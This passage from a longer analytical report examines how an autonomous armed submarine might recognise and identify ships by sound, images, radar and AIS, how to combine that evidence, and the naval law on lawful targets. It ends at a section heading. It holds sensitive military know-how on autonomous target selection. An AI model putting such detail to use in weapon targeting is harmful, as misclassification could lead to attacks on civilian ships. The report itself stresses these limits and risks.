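An analyst reads the shaft rate and the number of blades from these lines. If the lines are 2 hertz apart, the shaft is turning twice a second, and if the fifth line is much the strongest, the propeller probably has five blades. The number of blades matters because four blades turning 2.5 times a second would produce the same blade rate of 10 hertz. An analyst who also knows how far a ship of that type travels per turn of the propeller can estimate its speed.

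DEMON depends on bubbles, so a slow, quiet vessel may produce few DEMON lines or none.

Engineers have been turning this kind of reasoning into software for decades. *A Review of Underwater Target Recognition Based on Passive Sonar Acoustic Signals* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that human listeners work slowly and that their judgement varies with mood, health and surroundings. It also describes an expert system from 1990 that sorted vessels into four classes using nine features, including blade count, shaft speed and type of transmission. These features all describe how a vessel is propelled, so they would not separate a merchant tanker from a naval supply ship with the same machinery.

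### Older weapons that choose by sound

Some weapons selected targets by sound long before machine learning. In 1943 Germany introduced the T5, a torpedo that homed in on the propeller noise of convoy escorts, and the United States introduced the Mk 24, which aircraft dropped to attack submarines. Both detected sound at about 24,000 hertz, where the wavelength is only 6 centimetres, so a torpedo half a metre across could detect which side a sound was louder on and steer towards that side.

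These torpedoes responded to loud noise in one frequency band and could not distinguish one vessel's propeller from another's. German submarine crews had orders to dive and go silent after firing a T5, because it could home in on their own boat. Anti-submarine torpedoes are also commonly set not to attack above a certain depth, which protects surface ships without the torpedo having to identify them.

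The US Navy's Mk 60 CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, came closer to classifying vessels. CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was a Mk 46 torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. The mine listened for submarines, ignored surface ships, and released the torpedo without human approval when a submarine came within range.

CAPTOR shows that a weapon can classify targets by sound and attack without a human, but it only had to distinguish submarines from surface ships. This is fairly simple because they differ in depth as well as sound, and there are no merchant submarines to mistake for military ones. The people who laid the mine also chose a place and time in which they expected enemy submarines. An armed XLUUV hunting surface warships would have to distinguish them from merchant ships at the same depth, many of which are louder than the warships. Current research on such finer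 distinctions mostly uses learned classifiers.

### How a learned classifier works

*UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026), funded by the US military research agency DARPA, describes a typical system. The system takes a recording from a hydrophone about 100 metres deep, converts it to 20,000 samples per second and cuts it into five-second segments, each a list of 100,000 numbers.

The software then turns each segment into a spectrogram, a picture that shows how strong the sound is at each frequency and moment. LOFAR also produces spectrograms, but with much finer frequency resolution. The simpler of the two versions that Hashemi and colleagues tested uses stretches of 512 samples, or about 26 milliseconds, so it can't separate frequencies less than about 39 hertz apart. The 2 and 10 hertz lines from the earlier example would merge. The classifier could still detect the propeller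 from a flicker across the picture, much as DEMON does, but it could not read the shaft rate from a line.

The other version spaces frequencies on the mel scale, which imitates human hearing:

m = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

where f is the frequency in hertz. On this scale, the lowest 1,000 hertz take up about a third of a picture that runs to 10,000 hertz, compared with a tenth on an ordinary scale. Many ship tones lie in that part of the range, which may be why the mel version did better with every network that Hashemi and colleagues tested.

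The spectrogram then goes into a neural network, a program that passes the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic. Hashemi and colleagues took networks that other researchers had trained on ordinary photographs and trained them further on ship sounds.

The last layer produces one number for each class. A formula called softmax converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

score of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (sum of exp(z) over all classes)

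where z is the network's number for each class. If the network returns 3 for tanker, 2 for cargo ship, 1 for tug and 0 for passenger ship, the scores are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

Finally, the software compares the highest score with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 it would report a tanker, and with 0.8 it would report no label and perhaps keep listening. A higher threshold usually reduces wrong labels but leaves more contacts unlabeled.

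Because the scores must add up to 1, a network trained on only four classes divides the total among those four, whatever the sound. It would give a frigate scores for tanker, cargo ship, tug and passenger ship, and one of them could be high. A threshold would catch the error only if all four scores fell below it.

Listening for longer gives the software more segments to average, 12 for each minute of sound, but this helps less because errors tend to concentrate on particular ships. Hashemi and colleagues trained a second program to predict, without using the sound, whether the classifier had labelled a segment correctly. Always guessing "correct" would have been right 62 per cent of the time, and using the ship's identity raised this to about 77 per cent. If the classifier gets a ship wrong in one segment, it will probably get the same ship wrong in the next, and averaging could then make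 a wrong answer look more certain.

The best network had the most trouble with tankers, which it often confused with cargo ships. An autonomous submarine would therefore have difficulty recognizing the tanker from the first section as a tanker, even before it had to determine whether the ship belonged to a navy.

### The public data sets

A classifier can only learn the classes in its training data. The table lists the main public collections of ship sounds. Most of the figures come from *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026).

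| Data set | Where recorded | Approximate length | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShipsEar (2016) | Atlantic coast of Spain | 3 hours | 11 vessel types and natural noise |
| DeepShip (2021) | British Columbia, Canada | 47 hours | Cargo, passenger, tanker and tug |
| QiandaoEar22 (2024) | Qiandao Lake, China | 31 hours | 20 target labels |
| Oceanship (2024) | British Columbia, Canada | 121 hours | 15 vessel types |
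| IARA (2025) | Santos Basin, Brazil | 130 hours | 34 vessel types in 8 groups |
| UniqueShip (2026) | British Columbia, Canada | 3,437 hours | 11 vessel types and background |
| ONCship (2026) | British Columbia, Canada | 4,521 hours | 22 vessel types |

ShipsEar contains only 90 recordings. They total three hours and cover 11 vessel types, so there is little audio for each type. *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (2024) lists the types as dredgers, fishing boats, motorboats, mussel boats, ocean liners, passenger ships, ro-ro ships (which carry vehicles), sailing boats, pilot ships, trawlers and tugs.

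DeepShip contains recordings of 265 ships in four classes. Each class has between 10 and 13 hours of sound, but the number of ships per class varies widely. According to Hashemi and colleagues, the tanker recordings come from 133 ships and the tug recordings from only 17. A network could learn to recognize those 17 tugs without learning much about how tugs sound in general.

The four Canadian sets all draw on Ocean Networks Canada, an observatory that publishes recordings from hydrophones on the seabed. Their labels come from AIS, the radio broadcasts in which ships report their identity, type and position. For ONCship, Cao and colleagues began with about 20,000 hours of sound from six stations. When AIS showed exactly one ship within 2 kilometres of a hydrophone, they gave the recording that ship's label. About 3,107 hours have a single ship and a label, and another 929 hours contain several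 ships at once.

This method can produce very large data sets, but they consist almost entirely of nearby ships. In the earlier sonar example, the vehicle could barely detect a loud ship at 18 kilometres. With spherical spreading, that ship's sound would arrive 19 dB weaker than it would from 2 kilometres, so the vehicle would often have to classify much fainter sounds than those in the training data.

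### Whether the public data include warships

Few public recordings of warships exist, and they are poorly suited to testing a classifier. ShipsEar and DeepShip include no military vessel types. *QiandaoEar22* (Du and Hong, 2024) mentions some small earlier data sets that include navy vessels. Xu and colleagues list Historic Naval Sound and Video, which has 16 classes and samples of 2.5 seconds. It appears to come from an archive that, according to the catalogue *open access underwater acoustics data*, contains submarines and surface ships from the Second World War era, so it is of little use for recognising a modern frigate.

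Among the large modern datasets, ONCship has 3,834 ten-second clips labelled "Military", which is about 10.7 hours of sound, or one in every 290 labelled clips. It has 237,238 clips of tugs. *Oceanship* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) includes "Military ship" in a list of text labels that its model can match to a sound, but this does not show that any of its recordings contain one.

ONCship's military label has several weaknesses as test data. It comes from the ships' own broadcasts, so it covers only military vessels that were announcing themselves, probably on routine peacetime trips. It also does not distinguish a frigate from a naval tug. Cao and colleagues count clips rather than ships for each label, and their limit of 1,500 one-minute recordings per vessel would allow all the military clips to come from a single ship. They tested vessel-type classification on ShipsEar and DeepShip,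 so none of those results covers the military label.

Navies have better recordings but rarely share them. Military databases are mostly secret, according to *Underwater Target Recognition based on Multi-Decision LOFAR Spectrum Enhancement* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2021), and Xu and colleagues say cost and defence sensitivity are reasons most underwater data remain unpublished. Even a US Navy lieutenant's thesis, *Classification of Surface Vessels Using Underwater Acoustic Data and Machine Learning* (Henderson, 2023), relied on ShipsEar.

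As a result, people outside navies cannot properly test a claim that a system recognises warships. They can measure how often software confuses a tanker with a cargo ship, but not how often it misses a modern frigate or labels a merchant ship as one. The second error could lead to an attack on civilians. A manufacturer might quote a high accuracy from civilian data, but that figure would not measure either error.

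The number of ships in a test matters more than the hours of recordings. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n independently chosen ships, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than one warship in ten would therefore take about 30 different warships with no misses, and showing that it mislabels fewer than one merchant ship in 1,000 would take about 3,000 merchant ships with no errors. UniqueShip has enough civilian ships for the merchant ship test, but no public dataset is known to have enough modern warships for the warship test.

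Training on more ships also improves accuracy. When Hashemi and colleagues doubled the number of ships in their data, accuracy rose by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when they doubled the hours of recordings. A navy can record its own and its allies' ships as often as it likes, but it probably has fewer recordings of an adversary's ships, especially in the condition in which they would fight.

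Training software on merchant ships and treating anything unfamiliar as a possible warship would not reliably solve the problem, because research vessels, yachts and unusual cargo ships would be unfamiliar too. An unknown sound may be a good reason for a vehicle to investigate, but it is weak evidence that the vessel is military.

### A language model that reports its evidence

Most classifiers return a label and a score without identifying which features of the sound led to them. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed a system that also generates a short report of the acoustic evidence. Its two main parts are an encoder that analyses the sound and a language model that turns the analysis into text.

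The encoder receives three pictures of the same eight-second recording: a mel spectrogram, a fine-grained picture of tones similar to LOFAR, and a DEMON picture. Zhang and colleagues trained it to estimate the shaft rate, whether that rate is rising or falling, the blade rate and the machinery tones. Another component converts the results into a form that the language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, can process. The language model then outputs the ship's name, how it is moving, the frequencies and the estimated signal-to-noise ratio.

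Combining the three pictures made the encoder considerably more accurate. With fairly clear signals, it put the shaft rate in the correct quarter-hertz band 81 per cent of the time from the mel spectrogram alone, 93 per cent from the tones alone and 65 per cent from DEMON alone. It reached 99.5 per cent with all three and a mechanism that weights them differently for each task.

The complete system identified the correct ship in 99.2 per cent of recordings when the signal was between 5 dB weaker and 5 dB stronger than the noise, and in 97.7 per cent when the signal was 5 to 20 dB weaker. Its average error in the mean shaft rate was about 0.01 hertz in both cases.

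These results come from a much easier problem than classifying vessels at sea. Zhang and colleagues simulated the sounds of four research vessels, mixed them with real ocean noise, and used the same four vessels in training and testing. They generated the sounds from the following properties.

| Vessel | Propeller blades | Shaft rate | Machinery tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar Dyson | 5 | 1.55–2.25 Hz | 120 and 240 Hz |
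| Celtic Explorer | 5 | 2–3 Hz | 50 and 75 Hz |
| G.O. Sars | 4 | 1.8–2.7 Hz | 36 and 60 Hz |
| Ángeles Alvariño | 5 | 1.8–2.8 Hz | 48 and 96 Hz |

A shaft rate of 2.1 hertz would fit all four ships. A blade rate of 8.4 hertz would then point to the G.O. Sars, since the others would produce 10.5 hertz. Zhang and colleagues designed the overlaps so that no single property would identify a ship. But each machinery tone in the table belongs to only one ship, so a program that read one correctly could identify the ship from that tone alone. Real ships often share machinery frequencies, because many have generators that supply power at 50 or 60 hertz. Thousands of ships at sea are also missing from the list.

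General-purpose language models do much worse on underwater sound. Zhang and colleagues cite UA-Bench, a test of nine open audio models without special training. The best model chose the right detailed category 13.1 per cent of the time, compared with 7.7 per cent for random guessing. The good results therefore seem to depend on the specialised encoder and training.

It is also unclear whether the written evidence explains the answer. In both sample reports that Zhang and colleagues publish, the ship's name comes before the frequencies, although they say the system states its evidence first and bases its decision on it. A language model produces text in order, so the name cannot depend on the frequencies written after it, although both depend on the same encoded sound. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether removing the features a report cites changes the answer.

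Even so, such reports could be useful on an uncrewed submarine. The language model has about four billion internal numbers, which take up about two gigabytes at four bits each, so it could plausibly run on board. One sample report of about 250 characters, or 2,000 bits, would take 25 seconds to send at 80 bits per second, the rate of NATO's acoustic standard. A supervisor could then check whether the reported blade count and shaft rate fit the type of ship the software named, but would still have to trust the software's measurements.

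## Identifying a particular ship and combining sensors

Classifying a contact as a frigate identifies only its type. A commander may also need to know whether it is a particular frigate, since a sister ship built to the same design could belong to a neutral navy. A classifier should give both ships the same label, so an identification system has to tell them apart.

Identifying a particular ship by sound is hard because sister ships have the same engines, gear ratios and number of propeller blades, so at the same speed their main tones fall at almost the same frequencies. The remaining differences are small, such as a worn bearing, a nicked blade or a pump that runs slightly faster than its twin. Many of these change the strength of a tone more than its frequency, and strength also varies with distance and the state of the water. The Doppler effect can hide small differences in frequency.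 In the earlier example, a closing speed of 10 metres per second moved a 60 hertz generator line by 0.4 hertz, which may well be more than the gap between two sister ships. Software can correct for this if it has several clear lines to compare. A repair can also change a ship's sound, so an old recording may no longer match it.

### Recognising a ship from an earlier recording

In *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, Tyagi (2026) tested whether software could recognise individual ships it had heard once or a few times before. The software keeps a gallery of earlier recordings, each labelled with the ship's identity and covering one passage of the ship past a hydrophone. The task is open-set, meaning that "none of these ships" is a possible answer.

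Tyagi compared three methods. In the neural method, a network turns each passage into a list of 512 numbers and ranks the gallery by how closely the lists agree. Adding a ship means storing its numbers, without retraining the network. Tonal matching extracts the steady lines from each recording, much as an analyst would with LOFAR, and measures what share of them match. The combined method puts both scores on a common scale and averages them.

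The test used 40 ships from IARA, the Brazilian data set. The network had trained on 646 other ships. Three of the 40 had only one passage each, so the software had no second passage to find. The other 37 supplied 96 queries, and for each query the software ranked the remaining 98 passages.

| Method | Correct ship ranked first | Correct ship in the top ten | Median rank of the correct ship |
|---|---|---|---|
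| Neural | 0.25 | 0.53 | 8 |
| Tonal matching | 0.26 | 0.51 | 10 |
| Combined | 0.35 | 0.56 | 6 |

The neural method's first choice was wrong three times out of four, but picking passages at random would put the correct ship first only about 2 per cent of the time, so the recordings clearly contain information about identity. Combining the methods corrected 11 of the neural method's errors and introduced one, but this gain is uncertain. Tyagi made nine such comparisons, and even this one falls just short of statistical significance after a correction for their number.

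Rejecting unknown ships looks even harder. When the neural method is set so that its two error rates are equal, it rejects 26 per cent of correct matches and accepts 26 per cent of comparisons with the wrong ship. At that rate, a ship the system had never heard would match about 26 of 99 stored passages. A stricter setting would reduce false matches but lose more correct ones, and Tyagi has not calibrated one for use at sea.

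Tyagi concludes that the results support using the methods for triage, in which an analyst works through a shortlist, but not for identifying a ship. The study is a preprint. Tyagi has applied for a patent on parts of the method, which gives an incentive to overstate the results, so the modest conclusion is more credible. Triage would be difficult for an uncrewed submarine because a slow acoustic link could easily carry a list of ten candidates but not the recordings an analyst needs to choose between them.

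### Why some scores are much higher

The same software scored far better before Tyagi cleaned the data. IARA's catalogue sometimes lists a single passage under two or more recording numbers. A system can then match that day's background noise and appear to have recognised the ship. Tyagi compared the background sound in the recordings, found the duplicates and merged 115 recordings into 99 passages. Before the merging, the neural method put the correct ship first 41 per cent of the time, tonal matching 47 per cent and the combination 54 per cent. Merging lowered these scores by 16 to 21 percentage points, more than any difference between the methods. Similar leakage inflates scores for classifying ships by type.

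ShipsEar, a small Spanish data set that many researchers use, proved unsuitable for testing identification. Most of its repeat recordings are of a vessel arriving, waiting and leaving on the same day. Tyagi could extract only 14 queries, from five vessels. The neural method identified two correctly, about as many as expected by chance, and tonal matching identified none. On average, two recordings of the same vessel were less alike than two recordings of different vessels.

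When Tyagi put ShipsEar and IARA recordings in one gallery, the ShipsEar results seemed to improve greatly. The chance that a correct match scored higher than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 from guessing, was 0.86 in the mixed gallery and 0.56 with ShipsEar alone. But in the mixed gallery, the network could get credit for recognising which hydrophone had made a recording.

The system also performed poorly when the hydrophone changed. Tyagi tried 17 queries from seven ships recorded by a Canadian observatory, and no version of the software got more than one right. Further training on the observatory's recordings helped only with the ships in that training. This matters for a submarine because its gallery would probably include recordings from other submarines, aircraft buoys or seabed hydrophones. Tyagi tested single hydrophones, and an array might do better, but a navy would still have to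 show that the vehicle can match recordings from its own sensors to the stored signatures. It would also have to test ships at different speeds, which the public data did not allow.

Cao and colleagues report a higher figure on an easier task. Their network chose among 50 known ships and was right 53 per cent of the time, and the correct ship was in its top five about 69 per cent of the time. They split 100 hours of sound, an average of two hours per ship, into separate training, validation and test sets, and every test clip came from a ship on which the network had trained. The recordings of each ship came from voyages at least six hours apart, so the network was not simply matching clips from a single passage. The result suggests that a navy could do better with ships it has recorded many times. But neither study set out to distinguish sister ships, and Cao and colleagues' network had no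 option for a ship outside the 50.

### What other sensors cost in stealth

If sound can only narrow the list of possible ships, a submarine may need other evidence. Most of that evidence comes from light or radio waves, so the submarine must come close to the surface and raise a mast or float an antenna to collect it.

| Source | What it could add | Cost in stealth |
|---|---|---|
| Periscope camera | Shape, flag, markings and hull number | A mast and its wake that radar, cameras or lookouts may notice |
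| Infrared camera | Shape and hot areas, including at night | The same as a periscope camera |
| Intercepted radar | The type of radar and sometimes the individual set | An exposed antenna, though it can be small |
| AIS receiver | The name, type, position and course that a ship reports | An exposed antenna, though it can be small |
| Intelligence supplied before departure | Expected ships, recent positions and stored signatures | None at sea, but the information ages |

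None of these sensors needs to transmit. The risk comes from being shallow with a mast above the water, and it grows the longer the mast is up. A camera could quickly record the view all around for the software to examine after the vehicle dives. An antenna listening for AIS or radar may have to stay up longer, because it must wait for the other ship to transmit.

A raised mast can also carry a satellite antenna. Over a satellite link at a million bits per second, the vehicle could send a compressed picture of one million bits in about a second, compared with 17 minutes over an acoustic link at 1,000 bits per second. A human supervisor could then check the evidence as well as the software's conclusion. However, an adversary might detect the transmission.

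The curve of the Earth limits what a low mast can see. Ignoring the bending of light in the air, the greatest distance at which one object can see another is

distance in kilometres ≈ 3.57 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are their heights above the water in metres. From a camera one metre up, the horizon is about 3.6 kilometres away. If the tanker from the earlier example is 20 kilometres away, its lowest 21 metres are below the horizon, and the camera would see little more than the top of the superstructure. At 10 kilometres, only the lowest three metres are hidden. A vehicle may therefore have to move much closer to see a ship than to hear it.

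Radar interception can work farther out. As with active sonar, the outgoing pulse is much stronger than its echo, so the submarine can often detect a ship's radar before that radar could detect the mast. Software can compare the radar's frequency, pulse interval and antenna rotation rate with a library of known radars. An air-defence radar would be strong evidence of a warship, but a navigation radar would be weak evidence either way because warships and merchant ships both use them. Warships can also switch their radars off, so the absence of a radar signal does not rule out a warship.

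### Recognising ships in images

Published tests on photographs give much better results than those on sound. *Multi-Scale Correlation-Aware Transformer for Maritime Vessel Re-Identification* (Liu, 2025) describes a network trained to find other pictures of the same ship. Its first choice was correct 72.8 per cent of the time on a collection of 1,248 vessels and 96.1 per cent on one of 163 warships. The best competing method reached 68.2 and 92.1 per cent.

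The warship figure probably overstates what a submarine could achieve. There were fewer ships to confuse, and many warships have large hull numbers, which a navy can paint over. The pictures also came from websites, where ships tend to be close and well lit. A camera just above the waves would often see a distant ship from an awkward angle, partly hidden by the swell.

Other image systems identify a ship's class but not the individual ship. *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection* (2026) describes one of the most detailed, which covers 106 types of ship in overhead images. Its reported score is 82.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines finding ships and labelling them correctly. Its most specific labels are classes such as the Arleigh Burke, an American destroyer class with more than 70 ships in service. Over 70 of the 106 types have fewer than 40 examples each, which gives the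 software little to learn from for those types.

A hull number could identify the individual ship as well as its class, if the camera can read it. *VICoT-Agent* (2025) gives an example in which software analysing an overhead image found two areas with hull numbers, which can reveal a warship's class and navy, but also labelled the suspected warship a cargo ship. An armed vehicle would need a rule for such contradictions, and the safe rule would be to withhold a label until something resolves them.

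This kind of detail is lost at a distance. *WUTDet* (2026), a data set of 100,576 pictures for collision avoidance, labels every vessel only as "ship". It treats ship type as unimportant for avoiding collisions, and small vessels in the pictures showed too little detail for reliable finer labels.

Infrared cameras work in the dark, but researchers have fewer images to test them with. According to *LSFDNet* (2025), the earlier public set of long-range infrared images, taken at 10 to 12 kilometres, contains only 28 different ships. A submarine might also have to match an infrared image with a stored daylight photograph. Thermal cameras record heat, so painted markings that identify a ship by day may be faint or invisible. *Beyond Weight Adaptation* (2025) addresses this matching problem using images of 138 ships in visible, near-infrared and thermal light.

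Satellite images can help before the vehicle leaves port. *Identification of Ships in Satellite Images* describes a system that works like face recognition, built with 16,000 images of 7,000 ships. The later *Self-Supervised Ship Identification in Optical Satellite Imagery* (2026) reports almost 32 per cent higher accuracy than baseline models after training first on unlabelled images. In one case the gain equalled that from doubling the labelled data. A navy could use such systems to identify ships in an area even if they had switched off AIS. But a ship at 15 knots can travel about 670 kilometres in a day, so an old position is little help in finding it during a patrol of several weeks. Intelligence about a ship's appearance, radar and sound should remain useful for longer.

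### AIS and the meaning of silence

AIS is the most direct way to identify a ship, because ships use it to broadcast their own names. According to *ShipEcho* (2026), international rules require it on ships above 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, cargo ships above 500 on other voyages and all passenger ships. Warships are exempt. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, notes that crews enter the name and type by hand and that the entries are unreliable in practice. A ship can also broadcast false data on purpose.

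Many civilian vessels do not transmit AIS, so a missing signal does not show that a vessel is a warship. The share depends heavily on the place and the type of vessel. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) estimates that AIS does not track 16 per cent of vessels in the bay. The figure is 9 per cent for non-fishing vessels and 87 per cent for fishing vessels. For the Baltic Sea and the Skagerrak, *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* (2025) gives 21 per cent, based on data from 2017 to 2021. Some of these vessels do not have to carry AIS, some crews forget to switch it on, and others choose to go unnoticed for legitimate or illegitimate reasons.

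Large merchant ships also turn off AIS. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) cites an estimate that ships sailing with AIS off carry around two fifths of recorded seaborne crude oil. The share jumped when the price cap on Russian oil took effect, and the practice is concentrated at Baltic and Black Sea ports. The proportion of tankers sailing with AIS off may be different, but a rule that treated a missing AIS signal as suspicious could flag many civilian ships in those waters.

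The vehicle must also work out which broadcast belongs to which contact. Passive sonar may give the bearing to within a degree, or 350 metres to either side at 20 kilometres, but leave the distance uncertain by several kilometres. If two ships lie in nearly the same direction, the software could give one ship the other's name, or treat a ship that is broadcasting as silent. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) treats the related task of matching AIS with detected radio signals as a data-fusion problem in its own right. Distant ships will also seem silent even when their AIS is working, because a receiving antenna one metre above the water can pick up a transmitter 25 metres up from only about 25 kilometres away.

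### Combining the evidence

Sensor fusion means combining evidence from several sensors into one judgement. The result depends on both the sensors and the base rate, which is the share of warships among all contacts. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

Suppose that 2 of 200 contacts are warships. A classifier raises an alarm for 95 per cent of warships and, wrongly, for 5 per cent of merchant ships. On average it raises 1.9 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones, so the probability that an alarm comes from a warship is

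1.9 / (1.9 + 9.9) = 16 per cent

The classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of warships and 95 per cent of merchant ships, but most of its alarms are false because merchant ships outnumber warships by 99 to 1. In the North Sea count mentioned earlier, 5 of 1,321 ships were naval vessels, so only 7 per cent of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. With 2 warships among 200 ships, 91 per cent of its alarms could be correct without help from other sensors if it mistook only one in 1,000 merchant ships for a warship.

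AIS can supply a second piece of evidence. Suppose that 80 per cent of warships are silent and only 4 per cent of merchant ships. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, is simplest when the probabilities are written as odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (rate among warships / rate among merchant ships)

The odds that the ship is a warship start at 2 to 198, or 1 to 99. An alarm is 19 times as likely from a warship as from a merchant ship (0.95 / 0.05), and AIS silence is 20 times as likely (0.80 / 0.04). Together, they raise the odds to 19 × 20 / 99, or about 3.8 to 1, which is a probability of 79 per cent. If 40 per cent of merchant ships have switched AIS off, silence is only twice as likely from a warship, and the probability falls to 28 per cent.

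| Evidence about a contact | Warships that fit | Merchant ships that fit | Probability of a warship |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| Alarm | 1.9 | 9.9 | 16% |
| Alarm and silence, with 4% of merchant ships silent | 1.52 | 0.40 | 79% |
| Alarm and silence, with 40% of merchant ships silent | 1.52 | 3.96 | 28% |
| Alarm and an AIS broadcast, with 4% of merchant ships silent | 0.38 | 9.50 | 4% |

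The sensors are equally good in both silent cases, and only the merchant crews' behaviour differs. A rate measured in one sea may be badly wrong in another, or in the same sea after new sanctions. The software would still report 79 per cent until someone updated the rate.

At 79 per cent, there is still about one chance in five that the contact is a merchant ship. To reach 99 per cent, the vehicle would need further evidence that is about 26 times as likely to come from a warship as from a merchant ship. An intercepted military radar signal or a clear picture might provide it. These calculations don't determine which navy the warship belongs to.

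### When two sensors make the same mistake

Multiplying 19 by 20 assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent within each group. Merchant ships that set off a false alarm must be no more likely to be silent than other merchant ships, and warships that the classifier detects must be as likely to be silent as those it misses.

The way researchers label public data sets gives a reason to doubt this. In the large Canadian sets, the labels come from AIS, so a vessel that never broadcasts does not enter the training data under its own type. A classifier trained on such data will probably make more mistakes with these vessels. A vessel's failure to broadcast would then both leave it missing from AIS and make it more likely to set off a false alarm.

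Suppose the 4 per cent of merchant and other civilian vessels that are silent, about eight of the 198, are all fast fishing boats of a kind missing from the training data. If the classifier labels half of them warships, it produces about four false alarms from silent vessels. The other six come from the 190 vessels that broadcast. The classifier's overall false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent and the overall rate of silence is still 4 per cent, but the probability of a warship after an alarm and silence is

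1.52 / (1.52 + 3.96) = 28 per cent

instead of 79. If the classifier labels all eight boats warships, the probability is 16 per cent, the same as for an alarm alone, so the AIS evidence adds nothing. A test that measured each sensor separately would find the expected error rates and miss the problem.

Distance can have a similar effect. A merchant ship 30 kilometres away may be too faint to classify reliably and too far away for a low antenna to receive its AIS. Evidence that seems independent can also come from a single source. Reifschneider points out that some systems check whether a ship moves as expected for its type, but take both the type and the track from the same AIS messages, so anyone who controls the transmitter can make the two agree.

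Two programs that analyse the same recording are especially likely to fail together. In Tyagi's test, the neural method was right on 24 of the 96 queries and tonal matching on 25. If their successes had been independent, both would have been right on about 6 queries, but the published comparisons imply that both were right on 15 and both wrong on 62. Counting their agreement as two independent confirmations would therefore overestimate the chance that an identification is correct.

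Designers can avoid this by testing the sensors together on the same ships and measuring how often each combination of evidence occurs. That takes far more data than testing each sensor alone, because some combinations are rare. In the example with independent sensors, only about one merchant ship in 500 would both be silent and cause a false alarm, so a test with 1,000 merchant ships would find about two. For warships, a navy would need recordings, pictures and radio data from the same vessels, and no public collection is known to contain them.

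## When a vessel may lawfully be attacked

An autonomous submarine can identify a ship correctly without establishing whether the law allows an attack on it. For an enemy frigate, identification is almost enough, because a navy may attack enemy warships almost anywhere outside neutral waters. For most other ships, the lawfulness of an attack depends on who controls them, what they carry and what they are doing. A ship's legal status can therefore change during a voyage without any change in the sound it makes.

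### Where the rules come from

No single modern treaty sets out which ships a navy may attack. Most of the treaties on naval warfare date from 1907, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers that later wars showed they were obsolete. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 protects hospital ships and people wounded or shipwrecked at sea, but it contains little about which other ships are lawful targets.

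Experts and officials from 24 countries met between 1987 and 1994 to fill the gap, and produced the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994). It does not bind governments, but the ICRC calls it the main reference on the subject. The US Naval War College published a newer guide, *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare, Second Edition*, in 2025. It is intended to restate current law without proposing improvements.

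Fink (2025), in *The Newport Manual*, calls the older San Remo Manual authoritative but partly outdated, and finds critical differences between the two manuals. A project to update the San Remo Manual began in 2019, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual launching the drafting phase of the project*.

### Warships, merchant ships and protected ships

Both manuals allow a navy to attack only military objectives. The San Remo Manual defines a ship as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Warships normally meet this definition by their nature. A merchant ship is a civilian object unless its use or cargo brings it within the definition.

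| Category | Definition in the San Remo Manual, shortened | May a navy attack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy warship | Belongs to a state's armed forces, bears its marks, and has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline | Yes, unless it has surrendered or is otherwise exempt |
| Enemy auxiliary | Another vessel that the armed forces own or exclusively control, in government non-commercial service for the time being | Yes, on the same terms |
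| Enemy merchant vessel | In commercial or private service | Only if its conduct or cargo makes it a military objective |
| Neutral merchant vessel | The same, under a neutral flag | Only for listed conduct or cargo, in some cases only after a warning |
| Protected vessel | Includes hospital ships, small coastal fishing boats, passenger ships carrying only civilians, ships with an agreed safe conduct, and lifeboats | No, while it meets the conditions of protection |

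The definitions of warship, auxiliary and merchant vessel exclude customs and police ships. An armed police cutter is therefore not legally a warship, even though it may look and sound like a small one.

A protected vessel must keep to its normal, innocent role, submit to inspection and obey orders to stop or move away. An enemy flag is conclusive evidence that a merchant ship is an enemy ship, but a neutral flag is only provisional evidence that it is neutral. The distinction matters because an enemy merchant ship armed heavily enough to damage a warship may become a target, while a neutral one may not be attacked merely for carrying weapons.

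*The updated ICRC Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention* (Demeyere, Henckaerts and colleagues, 2016) explains that the law of the sea's definition of a warship also applies to the Convention. That definition mentions a crew, so an autonomous submarine might not qualify, and in the traditional view only warships may carry out attacks at sea. According to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), an autonomous vessel can still have a commander and crew who serve ashore or aboard another ship. Kraska, a co-author of the Newport Manual, also reads the US Navy's 2022 handbook for commanders as allowing uncrewed vessels to attack military objectives. On this view, an attack is not unlawful merely because the attacking vessel has no one on board.

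Lawyers disagree more about whether trade that funds a war is a lawful target. Kraska (2025), in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea in the New Era*, counts seaborne trade that sustains the enemy's war effort as a military objective. The San Remo experts considered a category for ships integrated into a "war-fighting or war-sustaining effort". In the published commentary, *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, Doswald-Beck (1995) lists it among the categories that needed thorough discussion. The manual's final text refers instead to an effective contribution to military action.

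Suppose a merchant tanker carries crude oil the enemy is exporting. The sale helps pay for the war, but the oil will not fuel warships. Under Kraska's approach, the tanker could be a lawful target, while the San Remo wording would probably protect it. Better sensors would not resolve this disagreement, so a navy would have to choose its interpretation before the submarine sailed.

### The duty to check before attacking

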